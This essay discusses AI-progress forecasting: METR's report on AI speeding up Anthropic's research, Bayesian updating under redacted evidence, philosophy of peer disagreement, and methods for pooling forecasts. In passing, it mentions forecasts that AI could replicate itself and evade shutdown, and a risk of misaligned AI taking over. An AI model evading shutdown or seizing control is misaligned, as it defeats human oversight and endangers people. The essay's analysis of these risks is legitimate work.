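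Forecasters can also disagree about the shape of the trend. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong forum member dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways. A sudden jump when Anthropic's Mythos models arrived, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, fitted the points quite well. The size of the jump and the new growth rate affect forecasts differently, because a jump may never be repeated, whereas a steeper slope keeps raising later values.

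METR guesses that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that a hiring spree, a trove of new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but METR did not think they could explain why it lasted.

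METR saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its staff say they are not confident in this conclusion, and they changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

A reader can accept the observation without accepting the other two claims, but forecasts of an early SAR depend on attributing at least some of the speedup to AI. If progress runs at 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, then AI has raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. Lifland and colleagues derive the same figure from METR's report. The same arithmetic gives 1.3 if we start from the estimate for all developers, and 2.2 if we replace 1.9 with a more optimistic slope from its interval, say 2.5.

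### How far one result should move different people

Bayes' rule multiplies a person's prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so people who agree about the strength of the evidence can still end up with very different odds. In a hypothetical example, five readers consider the claim that AI will be able to do all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Four of them think METR's findings are four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. The fifth, Ella, thinks they are equally likely either way.

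| Reader | Credence before | Likelihood ratio | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20% | 4 | 50% |
| Ben | 50% | 4 | 80% |
| Carla | 1% | 4 | 4% |
| Dev | 95% | 4 | 99% |
| Ella | 20% | 1 | 20% |

Ana's odds go from 1:4 to 1:1, and Ben's go from 1:1 to 4:1. Carla also multiplies her odds by four, so she responds exactly as strongly as Ana, even though she moves by only three percentage points and someone might accuse her of ignoring the report. Percentage points are a bad measure of how open-minded someone is, especially near 0 or 100%.

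Ella's position is harder to judge, but it is reasonable if she can explain why she would have expected the same findings if the claim were false. She may have said in 2025, for example, that AI would soon speed up coding and routine experiments, but that research would then stall because AI was bad at choosing what to study. A report that Anthropic improves faster on well-specified tasks fits her view about as well as it fits Ana's. She should be able to name a result that would change her view, such as AI choosing productive research directions.

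Her position is unreasonable if she had predicted that AI would barely speed up research. Even if METR's findings aren't evidence about full automation, they should raise her estimate of how much AI already helps.

### The AI Futures Project's surprise

In August, the AI Futures Project published forecasts from a simulation of AI progress. Even with Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the probability of an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x or more by November was less than 4%. METR's figures put the speed-up five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest reason for their new forecasts, including the 35 to 65% chance of reaching their broader milestone, TED-AI, before 2028.

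In one method, they reran the old simulation and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figures. In those futures, the median date for an SAR was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median moved later because the remaining futures had slower growth.

This is a sound way to apply Bayes' rule if the simulation is right and the speed-up is real, but both are doubtful. Suppose a forecaster believed the 4% and thought METR was ten times as likely to report such a speed-up if it was real as if it wasn't. Her odds would rise from 1:24 to 10:24, a probability of about 29%. She should still think the true speed-up was probably smaller than 1.7, though larger than she had expected.

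If she becomes convinced that the speed-up is real, she has to doubt the simulation instead, which gave the speed-up only a 4% chance. Suppose she had been 80% confident in the simulation and thought a better model would have given the speed-up a 30% chance. Her confidence in the simulation falls to about 35%, because 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032, 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, and 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.06) ≈ 0.35. (The 80% and 30% are invented.) Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their model but reached no firm conclusion. The February date comes from the surviving runs of a model that had just failed a test, so it deserves little weight.

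Their forecast also draws on simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. One extended a graph of the share of Anthropic's research that AI does at each level of automation, and gave a date of late 2027. That graph is separate evidence from METR's index, although it also comes from Anthropic.

The group's priors matter too. Kokotajlo had already given an SAR even odds of arriving before 2029, so he needed to move his estimate by about a year. Someone whose median was 2045 could take the report just as seriously and still end up with a median well after 2027.

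### Should they have seen it coming?

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz says that anyone making a major update is probably wise to do so, but that the update "indicates you had previously made a mistake in your estimations." He had already made his own major updates and was surprised that so many people were surprised.

A large change in a forecast doesn't by itself show that the forecaster made a mistake. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is right to move to 100% when she sees it land heads. A rational forecaster's credence today should equal the average of the credences she might hold after seeing the evidence, weighted by how likely each one is.

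Ana can satisfy this rule and still move a lot. Suppose she starts at 20% on the claim, and thinks METR would report such findings with 80% probability if it is true and 20% if it is false. She therefore gives the findings a 32% chance of appearing. If they appear, she moves to 50%, and if they don't, she drops to about 6%. The weighted average is 0.32 × 50% + 0.68 × 6%, or about 20%, which is where she started.

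Mowshowitz has a better case if people had failed to use evidence that was already public, and some of it was. He points out that six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in the system card (a technical report on a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's higher figure came from adding newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz says the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Anyone who kept such an estimate after reading the system cards needed a reason to distrust them.

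Other public evidence pointed the other way. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

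The charge is fair against only some people. A reader who believed Anthropic's public report in August reasoned soundly from what the company had told her. The AI Futures Project also made its August forecast before the Opus 5.5 card came out, though it could have started revising that forecast in September.

Mowshowitz foresaw the report, but he still gives a lower probability for an SAR in 2027 than the forecasters whom the report surprised.

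### Faster research and superintelligence

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, but not whether automated research leads to superintelligence. Many people with late forecasts accept that AI may soon do AI research, but they expect superintelligence to take much longer because AI would still need data from other fields, and that data is slow to collect.

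He is right that the report gives such people no reason to change their minds about that step. It can still change their forecast of superintelligence, because the probability of reaching TED-AI through automated research is

P(SAR) × P(TED-AI | SAR)

Suppose the report raises two people's probability of an SAR in time from 20% to 60%. If an SAR does arrive in time, one person gives TED-AI a 50% chance of following before the deadline, and the other gives it 5%. The first person's forecast for TED-AI rises from 10% to 30%, and the second's from 1% to 3%. Both forecasts triple, so the report is evidence about superintelligence for each of them, but it doesn't change their most important disagreement, which is how likely TED-AI is to follow an SAR before the deadline.

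Davidson (2026) drew a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report*, ten days before Tadepalli. The METR report moved him strongly towards expecting early automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards. In his account of the feedback loop, better models supply more research labour, that labour has to add to the total research effort, and that effort has to produce better models. He thinks the report shows that the supply of labour responds to better models much more strongly than he had believed.

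Davidson is less sure that more labour will keep helping, and describes himself as less bullish than the AI Futures Project. He argues that if progress has doubled through extra labour alone, that refutes the strong view that research can go no faster than the supply of computing power allows. But a shortage of computing power could still appear later, and some new algorithms might work only in larger training runs, which more research labour can't provide. He thinks the evidence "still could go either way".

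### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Tadepalli's strongest objections concern what caused the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it, but did not publicly rule out experimental compute, which researchers use to test their ideas. A company has good reason to give researchers more experimental compute when they become more productive. Tadepalli therefore thinks Anthropic very likely did so, and expects experimental compute to matter about as much as AI's help.

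Davidson assumes that growth in labour has accelerated and growth in compute has not. The public part of METR's finding supports this assumption only for training compute.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers enough to explain the acceleration. The calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) shows how fast they would have to be. Cotra did not work on her METR colleagues' report or see the unredacted version.

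Better models come from training compute and from better algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, perhaps two to three times as fast. Cotra then assumes that research labour L and experimental compute C matter equally, so that the speed of algorithmic progress is proportional to

√L × √C

If C stays on its old trend, L has to rise by the square of the speed-up, so a speed-up of 2 to 3 times requires 4 to 9 times as much L. Each new discovery is also harder than the last, so researchers need still more help to keep up the pace, and Cotra puts the required increase today at perhaps 10 times.

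This is close to what Anthropic's own staff reported in informal Slack polls, where they said their latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra finds that the two figures match surprisingly well, while Tadepalli concludes from the same implication that something earlier in the argument must be wrong.

Tadepalli tests a smaller figure, a sevenfold speed-up, which he had used in an earlier defence of METR's findings. He says that in Greenblatt's model this would mean Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its experimental compute, than give up the best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, or 30% of their team's compute, to use the latest AI rather than GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times.

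In his headcount figures, making everyone s times faster is worth about as much as employing s² times as many people. A sevenfold speed-up is worth 49 times the staff, so the company could lose all but about 2% of its people and keep its original pace. With a speed-up of 1.3, it could lose about 40%. These conclusions sound absurd partly because adding people is a poor way to speed up research. Cotra similarly doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic this acceleration.

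The OpenAI figure is flawed too, since it comes from another company and leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave. Still, there is good reason to distrust the polls. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), a Spanish-language news report, METR considered them very weak evidence because employees answered with little effort, and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew how badly people had judged such gains in the past, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

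However, METR barely relied on the polls, so discrediting them doesn't refute its attribution. Doing so mostly removes the support that Cotra and others found in the agreement between the polls and the calculation.

The objection about compute makes the attribution easier to believe in one respect. In Cotra's formula, doubling experimental compute halves the increase in labour needed to double progress, from 4–9 times to 2–4.5 times, before allowing for harder discoveries. Researchers would therefore not have to be ten times faster. But AI would deserve less of the credit, unless we also credit it with making the extra compute worth buying.

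Tadepalli's own numbers don't fully explain the observation, either. He cites an estimate from Greenblatt's model that having twice the trend level of experimental compute would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. With the speed-up implied by OpenAI's survey, AI's help would add a factor of 1.10 to 1.12. Multiplying the two gives just under 1.4, which matches METR's estimate for all developers but is below the whole confidence interval for Anthropic. Tadepalli expects AI's true contribution to be somewhat higher than the survey implies. To explain the gap, he would still need a larger contribution from AI, much more experimental compute, some other cause, or a measurement that overstates the acceleration.

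He also points to Google DeepMind, whose new Gemini models have caught up with the leaders on public benchmarks. If better internal models gave OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage in research, it is hard to see how a company with weaker ones caught up. This counts against the idea that the leader's advantage compounds and becomes permanent. It bears less on the 80%, because DeepMind's AI could be speeding up its research too, and Tadepalli concedes that a gap in unreleased models probably remains.

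Finally, Tadepalli suspects that people update more readily towards early superintelligence than away from it. When the report came out, some people posted that it made them feel physically ill. Strong feelings don't show that an update is too large, though. The AI Futures Project also moved its dates later during 2025 before it moved them earlier, and Tadepalli himself moved to later dates after reflecting and seeing new evidence. A fair test would compare how the same people respond to equally strong evidence for and against early superintelligence.

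### Evidence that readers can't check

Outsiders can't settle the argument about experimental compute because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. According to Mowshowitz, METR submitted about 100 pages. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative," including most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal.

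Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would help other companies go faster and so increase the risk. That is a serious reason to withhold the evidence, but the redactions still make METR's work harder to check, as he accepted.

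We can calculate how much the redactions should weaken an update. Ana thinks METR would report these findings with 80% probability if her claim is true and 20% if it is false. If she also thinks there is a 10% chance that METR would have reported them whatever the hidden evidence looked like, those probabilities become 82% and 28%. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to about 2.9, and her credence in the claim rises from 20% to 42% instead of 50%. If she puts that chance at 50%, the ratio is only 1.5 and her credence rises to 27%.

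METR's record suggests that 50% would be far too high. It took no payment for the work beyond free use of Anthropic's models, and it has contradicted the company in public. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold already.

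In each case, METR took acceleration more seriously than Anthropic did. This might reflect a tendency towards alarm, but Mowshowitz remarked that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which is evidence against that explanation.

Independent evaluators can also misread ambiguous data. METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and its team had some internal disagreements, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence makes a stronger case than the public evidence. It may, but experts can still disagree about evidence that is more informative than a benchmark index. Anthropic also declined to share a small number of things even with METR.

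Doubt is therefore easier to defend for some of the claims than for others. A reader can reasonably say that the 80% might be 40%, because Anthropic won't share the evidence she would need to check it. It is also reasonable to think a bottleneck may be near, since METR isn't confident that there is none. The view that Anthropic's progress has not accelerated at all is harder to defend, though part of the evidence against it is scores for three unreleased models that outsiders can't yet test. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at the public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress.

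The lack of data affects the critics as well. Naam makes little use of Anthropic's data in his case against fast forecasts because the company has not released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. His evidence could be accurate for OpenAI and Google even if Anthropic is progressing faster.

A reader who distrusts the hidden evidence should stay closer to her prior, but she has no reason to assume that the evidence supports the opposite conclusion. If she doesn't trust Anthropic's claim of a speed-up near two, she also can't rely on its August statement that the factor was still below two. McCandlish has said that Anthropic will publish its own analysis. A figure for the growth of experimental compute would be especially useful, because it would show whether Tadepalli or Davidson has made the right assumption, even if Anthropic kept the methods behind the speed-up secret.

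## How far other people's disagreement should change a forecast

A reader who can't check the evidence behind METR's report can still find out what other informed people think of the report. Their opinions are evidence too, since informed people are more likely to believe a claim if it is true. Philosophers disagree about how much this evidence should count when it comes from an **epistemic peer**, someone about as well informed and reliable on the question as oneself.

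### Equal weight

Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines two friends who work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. They have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each has been right about as often as the other. Neither is tired or drunk tonight. Christensen thinks each of them should now consider the two answers about equally likely to be right.

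He reaches a similar conclusion in a case closer to AI forecasting. Two meteorologists with equally good records study the same data, and one puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. If they had been asked beforehand who would be more likely to have made a mistake in such a case, both would have said they were equally likely to have made one. They knew then that each would find their own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing now gives neither a reason to change that answer.

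The philosopher Adam Elga defends the same position, the **equal weight view**, by considering what happens if we favour our own judgment. Suppose you and a friend judge a long series of close horse races, and you consider her as good a judge as you are. Each time you disagree, you are 70% confident that you are right. After 100 disagreements, you will think you were right in about 70 of them and she was right in about 30, so you will conclude that you are the better judge without having learned the result of any race.

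Elga's equal weight view sometimes allows you to favor your own side. Under this view, when you disagree with someone, you should be as confident that you are right as you would have been before thinking the question through, had you known that you would disagree in these circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather and today is hot, you might reasonably be 80% confident that the mistake is hers.

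You may also have reason to favor your own answer when the other person's is absurd. If the friend at the restaurant says each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill, Christensen thinks you can more or less ignore her. Checking a share against the total is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and she evidently didn't do it.

On his view, you can't use the disputed reasoning itself to decide who made the mistake. A researcher who fears an AI catastrophe can't dismiss superforecasters for putting the risk too low, because that is the point in dispute. But she can cite their poor forecasts of AI's progress in mathematics, which anyone can check without taking a side on catastrophe.

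### What the evidence itself supports

In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly objects that the equal weight view ignores whether either person had good reasons. Suppose two peers study the same evidence, and one reaches a credence of 80% while the other reaches 20%. The equal weight view tells both to move to 50%. If the evidence supports 20% and the second peer recognized this, Kelly thinks she should move a little, because a peer's different answer is a sign that she may have made a mistake, but she shouldn't move as far as he does.

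Agreement also causes trouble for the equal weight view. Kelly imagines two peers whose evidence supports a credence of only 30%. Both misread it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%, and they settle on 80% when they meet. On the equal weight view, 80% is now the reasonable credence for both, even though neither had a good reason for a high credence before they met.

Kelly's alternative is the **total evidence view**, on which a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what peers conclude from it. A mathematician with a valid proof should become somewhat less sure of it if one colleague mistakenly rejects it, but the proof still supports her conclusion. She should become much less sure if every colleague independently rejects it, because the opinions of independent peers gradually outweigh everything else as their number grows.

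If Kelly is right, other people's opinions should matter least where people can inspect strong evidence for themselves. Anyone can look at Epoch AI's finding that progress on several tests has accelerated, so a peer's denial shouldn't much sway someone who has checked it carefully. There is far less evidence about whether safeguards would hold against a superintelligence, so opinions should carry relatively more weight on that question, although nobody has a record of being right about it.

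Kelly's view is hard to apply because the person who misread the evidence also believes she read it well. Kelly accepts that nobody can be certain of their own reading. His view is more useful for explaining who was reasonable than for deciding what two people who disagree should do next, except perhaps that they should go back over the evidence together and find the step where they start to disagree.

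Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, admits that the equal weight view can undermine itself. Kelly rejects the view and is presumably Elga's peer on the subject, so if Elga gave Kelly's opinion equal weight, he would have to half abandon the view. Elga's solution is to move toward peers' opinions on many subjects but not on how to handle disagreement. This exemption looks a bit convenient, but any rule that can require its own rejection probably needs one like it.

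### Can the same evidence support different credences?

Kelly argues that supporters of the equal weight view must accept the **uniqueness thesis**, the idea that for any claim and any body of evidence, exactly one credence is fully rational. Suppose instead that some evidence permits any credence between 65% and 70%. Two people at opposite ends of that range could learn of each other's opinion and both reasonably keep their own. Philosophers call the denial of uniqueness **permissivism**.

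The philosopher Roger White made an influential case against permissivism in 2005, although Kelly notes that he stopped short of endorsing uniqueness. White worries that permissivism would make belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits someone to believe either a claim or its opposite, thinking hard seems no more likely to lead her to the truth than taking a pill that gives her one of the two beliefs at random.

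Miriam Schoenfield, who defended permissivism in 2014, replies that people bring different standards to the evidence. Someone who thinks her own standards tend to lead to the truth won't regard her belief as a random pick, even if she grants that a person with other standards could be rational too. Brueckner and Bundy's *On "epistemic permissiveness"* (2012) and Meacham's *Impermissive Bayesianism* (2013) also conclude that White's arguments fail.

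Christensen gives an example that is harder to answer, in which two doctors in the same practice study the same patient. The first gives 65% credence to theory A, which is simpler, and the second gives it 35% because theory B fits the data slightly better. Theory A calls for an excruciating treatment. Christensen argues that the first doctor would be wrong to order it while telling his colleague that the evidence supports her 35% just as well as his 65%. If he thinks her way of weighing evidence is generally as accurate as his, he has no reason to expect his to be more accurate this time. He should either find fault with her weighting or move his credence towards hers.

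Schoenfield may be right about what a person can believe in private. But when people use a forecast to decide what happens to others, as they increasingly do with AI forecasts, it seems to need more support than the forecaster's confidence in her own standards.

Permissivism is also of limited help in the dispute over catastrophe. The adversarial collaboration ended with medians of 20% among the concerned participants and 0.12% among the sceptics, so their odds differ by a factor of about 200. A permissivist might call both figures reasonable, because the two groups start from different precedents and no rule determines which precedent to use. But the credences in Kelly's own example of a permissive case differ only slightly, and covering a gap this wide requires a much more generous permissivism. Even then, a government would have to choose a number.

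### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their current credences in an event are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have seen different evidence and never describe it to each other.

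The proof is short. Call the event A, the two credences q₁ and q₂, and the shared prior P. Let M be the sum of what is common knowledge between them. The first person's possible states of information divide M into separate cases. In every one of those cases her credence in A must be q₁, since otherwise q₁ would not be common knowledge. Adding up the cases gives

P(A and M) = q₁ × P(M)

The same reasoning applied to the second person gives

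P(A and M) = q₂ × P(M)

so q₁ = q₂. Both equations use the same P, and without a common prior the argument collapses.

AI forecasters start from different precedents, so they don't have a common prior. They also usually lack common knowledge of each other's forecasts, because they publish median dates for milestones that they define differently, and a reader often can't tell whether a forecast already takes other people's opinions into account.

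The collaboration came closer than public debate does to meeting Aumann's second condition, common knowledge of each other's credences, because participants spent eight weeks learning what their opponents thought and why. They still finished far apart. This shows that they were not perfect Bayesians with both a common prior and that common knowledge, but it doesn't show that either side was irrational. Aumann's theorem could show irrationality only if the two sides shared a prior, and the choice of prior is a large part of what they disagree about.

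### Who is a peer on AI?

Elga points out that someone can be your peer at arithmetic without being your peer in ethics. Similarly, someone can be your peer on one question about AI but not on another, because different groups know different things.

Superforecasters earned their reputation by predicting elections, economic figures and other outcomes in a world that mostly changes slowly. An AI researcher should probably defer to them on next year's GDP, but not on scores on the next AI benchmark.

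Machine-learning researchers understand how AI systems work, but judging when the systems will reach some level is a different skill. In the AI Impacts survey, their median dates differed by decades depending on whether the question was about occupations or tasks. It is hard to treat a date that depends so heavily on wording as a peer's considered opinion, although they could be excellent judges of whether a particular method will work.

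Staff at AI companies see models and internal data that outsiders don't, so they may know more than a peer would about the next six months. They also have money and reputations at stake, and their leaders have tended to be a little too optimistic about dates. What a company publishes may differ from what its staff believe. Anthropic's public and private risk reports differed in August, for example, so an outsider would need to find out what Anthropic believes before giving its opinion equal weight.

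None of these groups has a useful record of estimating the chance of catastrophe, so each person tends to judge the others by their views on related questions. Elga gives the example of Ann and Beth, friends with opposite politics who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion and doesn't count her as a peer on it. Likewise, worried researchers and sceptics may each think the other group is wrong about how fast automated research could go, what goals AI systems will have and how well governments respond to warnings.

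Elga's rule can let both sides discount each other's views, which seems to permit people to listen only to those who agree with them. He replies that if Ann sets aside her views on the whole cluster of issues, she has no definite opinion left about Beth's reliability, so the rule gives no guidance on that larger dispute. He adds that his view still requires much more deference than most people show.

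The defence that one has no basis for judging the other side is weaker in disputes about AI than in politics. The concerned participants and the sceptics expected similarly capable AI by 2100, and they can compare their forecasting records on questions that have already resolved.

### Many voices, fewer opinions

Agreement among a hundred experts is impressive if each worked out the answer alone. Kelly gives an example of experts who didn't, taken from the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that nearly all Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation accepted a certain distinction about meaning, while most of those trained at Harvard rejected it. Each group had found its own teachers persuasive, so counting the students' opinions in addition to the teachers' would mean counting the same opinions repeatedly.

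AI forecasters share sources in the same way. The AI Futures Project, Davidson and Mowshowitz all relied on the same METR report in November, so their agreement that AI research is speeding up is much weaker evidence than agreement among three separate investigations would be. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration weren't fully independent either. Most were superforecasters, and people who share a method can make the same mistake without speaking to each other.

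We can put a number on the loss. Suppose n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more people hardly helps, since even a million of them would be worth no more than two. (Nobody has measured the correlation for AI catastrophe, and 0.5 is only an illustration.)

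Deference makes double counting worse. If Ana moves her forecast towards Ben's out of respect for his judgement, and Carla then moves hers towards both, Carla counts Ben's opinion twice. Forecasters could prevent much of this by publishing two figures, one based only on their own reading of the evidence and one that also takes other people's views into account.

People also choose their fields partly because of what they already believe. Imagine that 1,000 graduates read the case for AI risk, and it convinces 100 of them. Half of the convinced go to work on AI safety, along with 1% of the rest. The field gains 50 people who accept the argument and nine who don't, so about 85% of its new members accept an argument that convinced only 10% of the graduates who read it. Most of the unconvinced do other work, and few of them write a rebuttal.

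The same effect can also make a group less worried. People who think building more powerful AI might kill everyone have a reason to avoid that work, so the staff of AI companies may be less worried than people with the same knowledge who chose not to work there.

Because of selection, the share of AI safety researchers who worry about AI is poor evidence of how strong the argument for worrying is. This doesn't show that the researchers are wrong, and they learn a great deal after they join the field. But an opinion counts for more when the person didn't start out with it. Mowshowitz remarks that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, which makes their finding more persuasive than it would be from people who had predicted it.

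### Turning two opinions into one number

Someone who decides to give two opinions equal weight still has to combine them, and "split the difference" can mean more than one thing. Take the collaboration's final medians of 20% and 0.12%. The simplest method is to average the probabilities:

(20% + 0.12%) / 2 ≈ 10%

Another method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The concerned group's odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the sceptics' odds are 0.0012/0.9988, or about 0.0012. This gives

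√(0.25 × 0.0012) ≈ 0.0173

which is a probability of 0.0173/1.0173, or about 1.7%. Nobody has changed their mind or found new evidence, yet one method gives a risk six times as high as the other.

The two methods give different results because averaging measures distance in percentage points, and on that scale 0.12% is practically zero. If the sceptics had said 0.00012%, a thousand times less, the average would still be 10%, but the geometric method would give 0.05%. The geometric method measures distance in ratios, so its odds of 0.0173 are one-fourteenth of the concerned group's and 14 times the sceptics'. On this scale, the 10% average is much closer to the concerned group's forecast, since its odds are about half of that group's and more than 90 times the sceptics'.

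The choice of averaging method matters much less when opinions are closer together. Kokotajlo's 50% and Erdil's 20% for an intelligence explosion before 2029 average to 35%, and the geometric method gives 33%.

Averaging is the right method if one of the two groups has a correct model of the world and we think each is equally likely to be that group. The overall risk is then half of 20% plus half of 0.12%, or about 10%. Averaging also prevents one extremely confident sceptic from making a risk disappear, whereas with the geometric method a single forecast of exactly zero would make the pooled risk zero, whatever everyone else thought.

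The geometric method makes more sense if we treat both figures as imperfect estimates of the same quantity, with errors that multiply. That is plausible when a risk estimate is the product of estimates for several steps, each of which could be two or three times too high or too low.

The geometric method also handles new evidence more consistently. Wilson (2010) showed in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* that when someone both gives peers equal weight and updates on other evidence, the order of the two steps can matter. Suppose both groups see a result that each considers four times as likely if catastrophe is coming. If we take the arithmetic mean first and then update, the risk rises from 10% to 31%. If each group updates first, they reach 50% and 0.48%, which average to 25%. The geometric method gives 6.5% in either order.

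However, pooling with the geometric mean can give a different total risk when forecasts are split into more detailed outcomes, even if each group's own total stays the same. Suppose the concerned group divides its 20% into 19% for extinction and 1% for collapse, while the sceptics divide their 0.12% into 0.02% and 0.10%. If we take the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes (extinction, collapse and neither) and rescale the results to add up to 100%, the total risk of catastrophe falls from 1.7% to 1.0%. Averaging gives 10% with or without the split.

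Both formulas go wrong when people hold separate pieces of evidence. Suppose two investigators start at 10%, and each finds an independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 9. Each ends up at 50%, so either formula would give a pooled figure of 50%. But someone with both clues would multiply the starting odds of 1:9 by 9 twice, giving 9:1, or 90%. Exchanging reasons is therefore better than exchanging numbers whenever there is time.

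The dispute over catastrophe seems to come more from two different models of the world than from noisy estimates of one quantity, so a single pooled number describes it badly. The median concerned participant gave a 25% chance that METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI can replicate and evade shutdown, and the median sceptic gave 1%. If that happens, a reader who had thought the two models equally likely should favour the concerned group's by 25 to 1. The median estimates of the risk of catastrophe in that case were 25% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics, so she should put the risk at about 24%. She could not work this out from the pooled 10% alone. Simply averaging the two revised estimates would give 13%, because that ignores how much more likely the concerned group had thought the finding was.

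A policymaker who has to make a single decision now may need only the average of the two models' forecasts. If she can act in stages, she needs to know what each model predicts, and she should keep some probability that both are wrong.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Averaging forecasters' central dates can produce a year that all of them rule out. If one forecaster is sure AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032 and another is sure it will arrive between 2046 and 2054, the average of their central dates is 2040. Averaging their whole distributions instead keeps both possibilities, in a forecast that spans 26 years.

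In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) argues that people should have "neither short timelines nor long timelines — but broad timelines", because experts still disagree after years of argument and new evidence. A narrow forecast implies that peers who predict other dates are very unlikely to see things more clearly than you do, when that happens about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all their insights.

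Ord adds that many well-known forecasters already have broad distributions. When Ord wrote in March, Kokotajlo thought AI was most likely to match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks in 2028. Kokotajlo's median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years ahead. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

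Ord suspects that some of the public dispute comes from people describing different parts of the same distribution. For example, one person says that AI could transform the world within a few years and another says that it will more likely take 10 or 20, but both statements are true on Ord's own forecast.

His argument depends on how many independent peers there are. If most forecasters with early dates rely on the same measurements, their agreement deserves less weight than their number suggests. The same is true of a panel of sceptics who share a method. The argument also doesn't determine where the middle of the distribution should be. A forecast with a median of 2032 can be as broad as one with a median of 2060, and choosing between them requires first-hand evidence.

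Lasting disagreement doesn't cancel new evidence either. By November, Kokotajlo's distribution had shifted much earlier since Ord described it, while Erdil, who had seen the same year's events, gave only about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029. Ord's point about peers still holds, and it suggests that someone who respects both men should hesitate to give a probability above 90% or below 5%.

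A wide range of possible dates doesn't justify picking a favourite. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside her town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts say it might not.

### Believing broadly and planning for early dates

A common reply is that people should plan mainly for early dates, whatever their median forecast, because their work would achieve more if AI comes soon. The usual reasons, given in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), are that fewer people are preparing for an early arrival and that the risk of AI takeover is greater if AI arrives early.

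This doesn't conflict with Ord's claim, because a plan depends on both how likely a scenario is and how much good one can do in it. Suppose a researcher accepts Ord's estimate of about a 20% chance that transformative AI arrives within five years. If her work would do five times as much good in that case as in the other 80%, the early scenario scores 0.2 × 5 = 1 and the later one 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. She should put the early scenario first even though she believes it probably won't happen.

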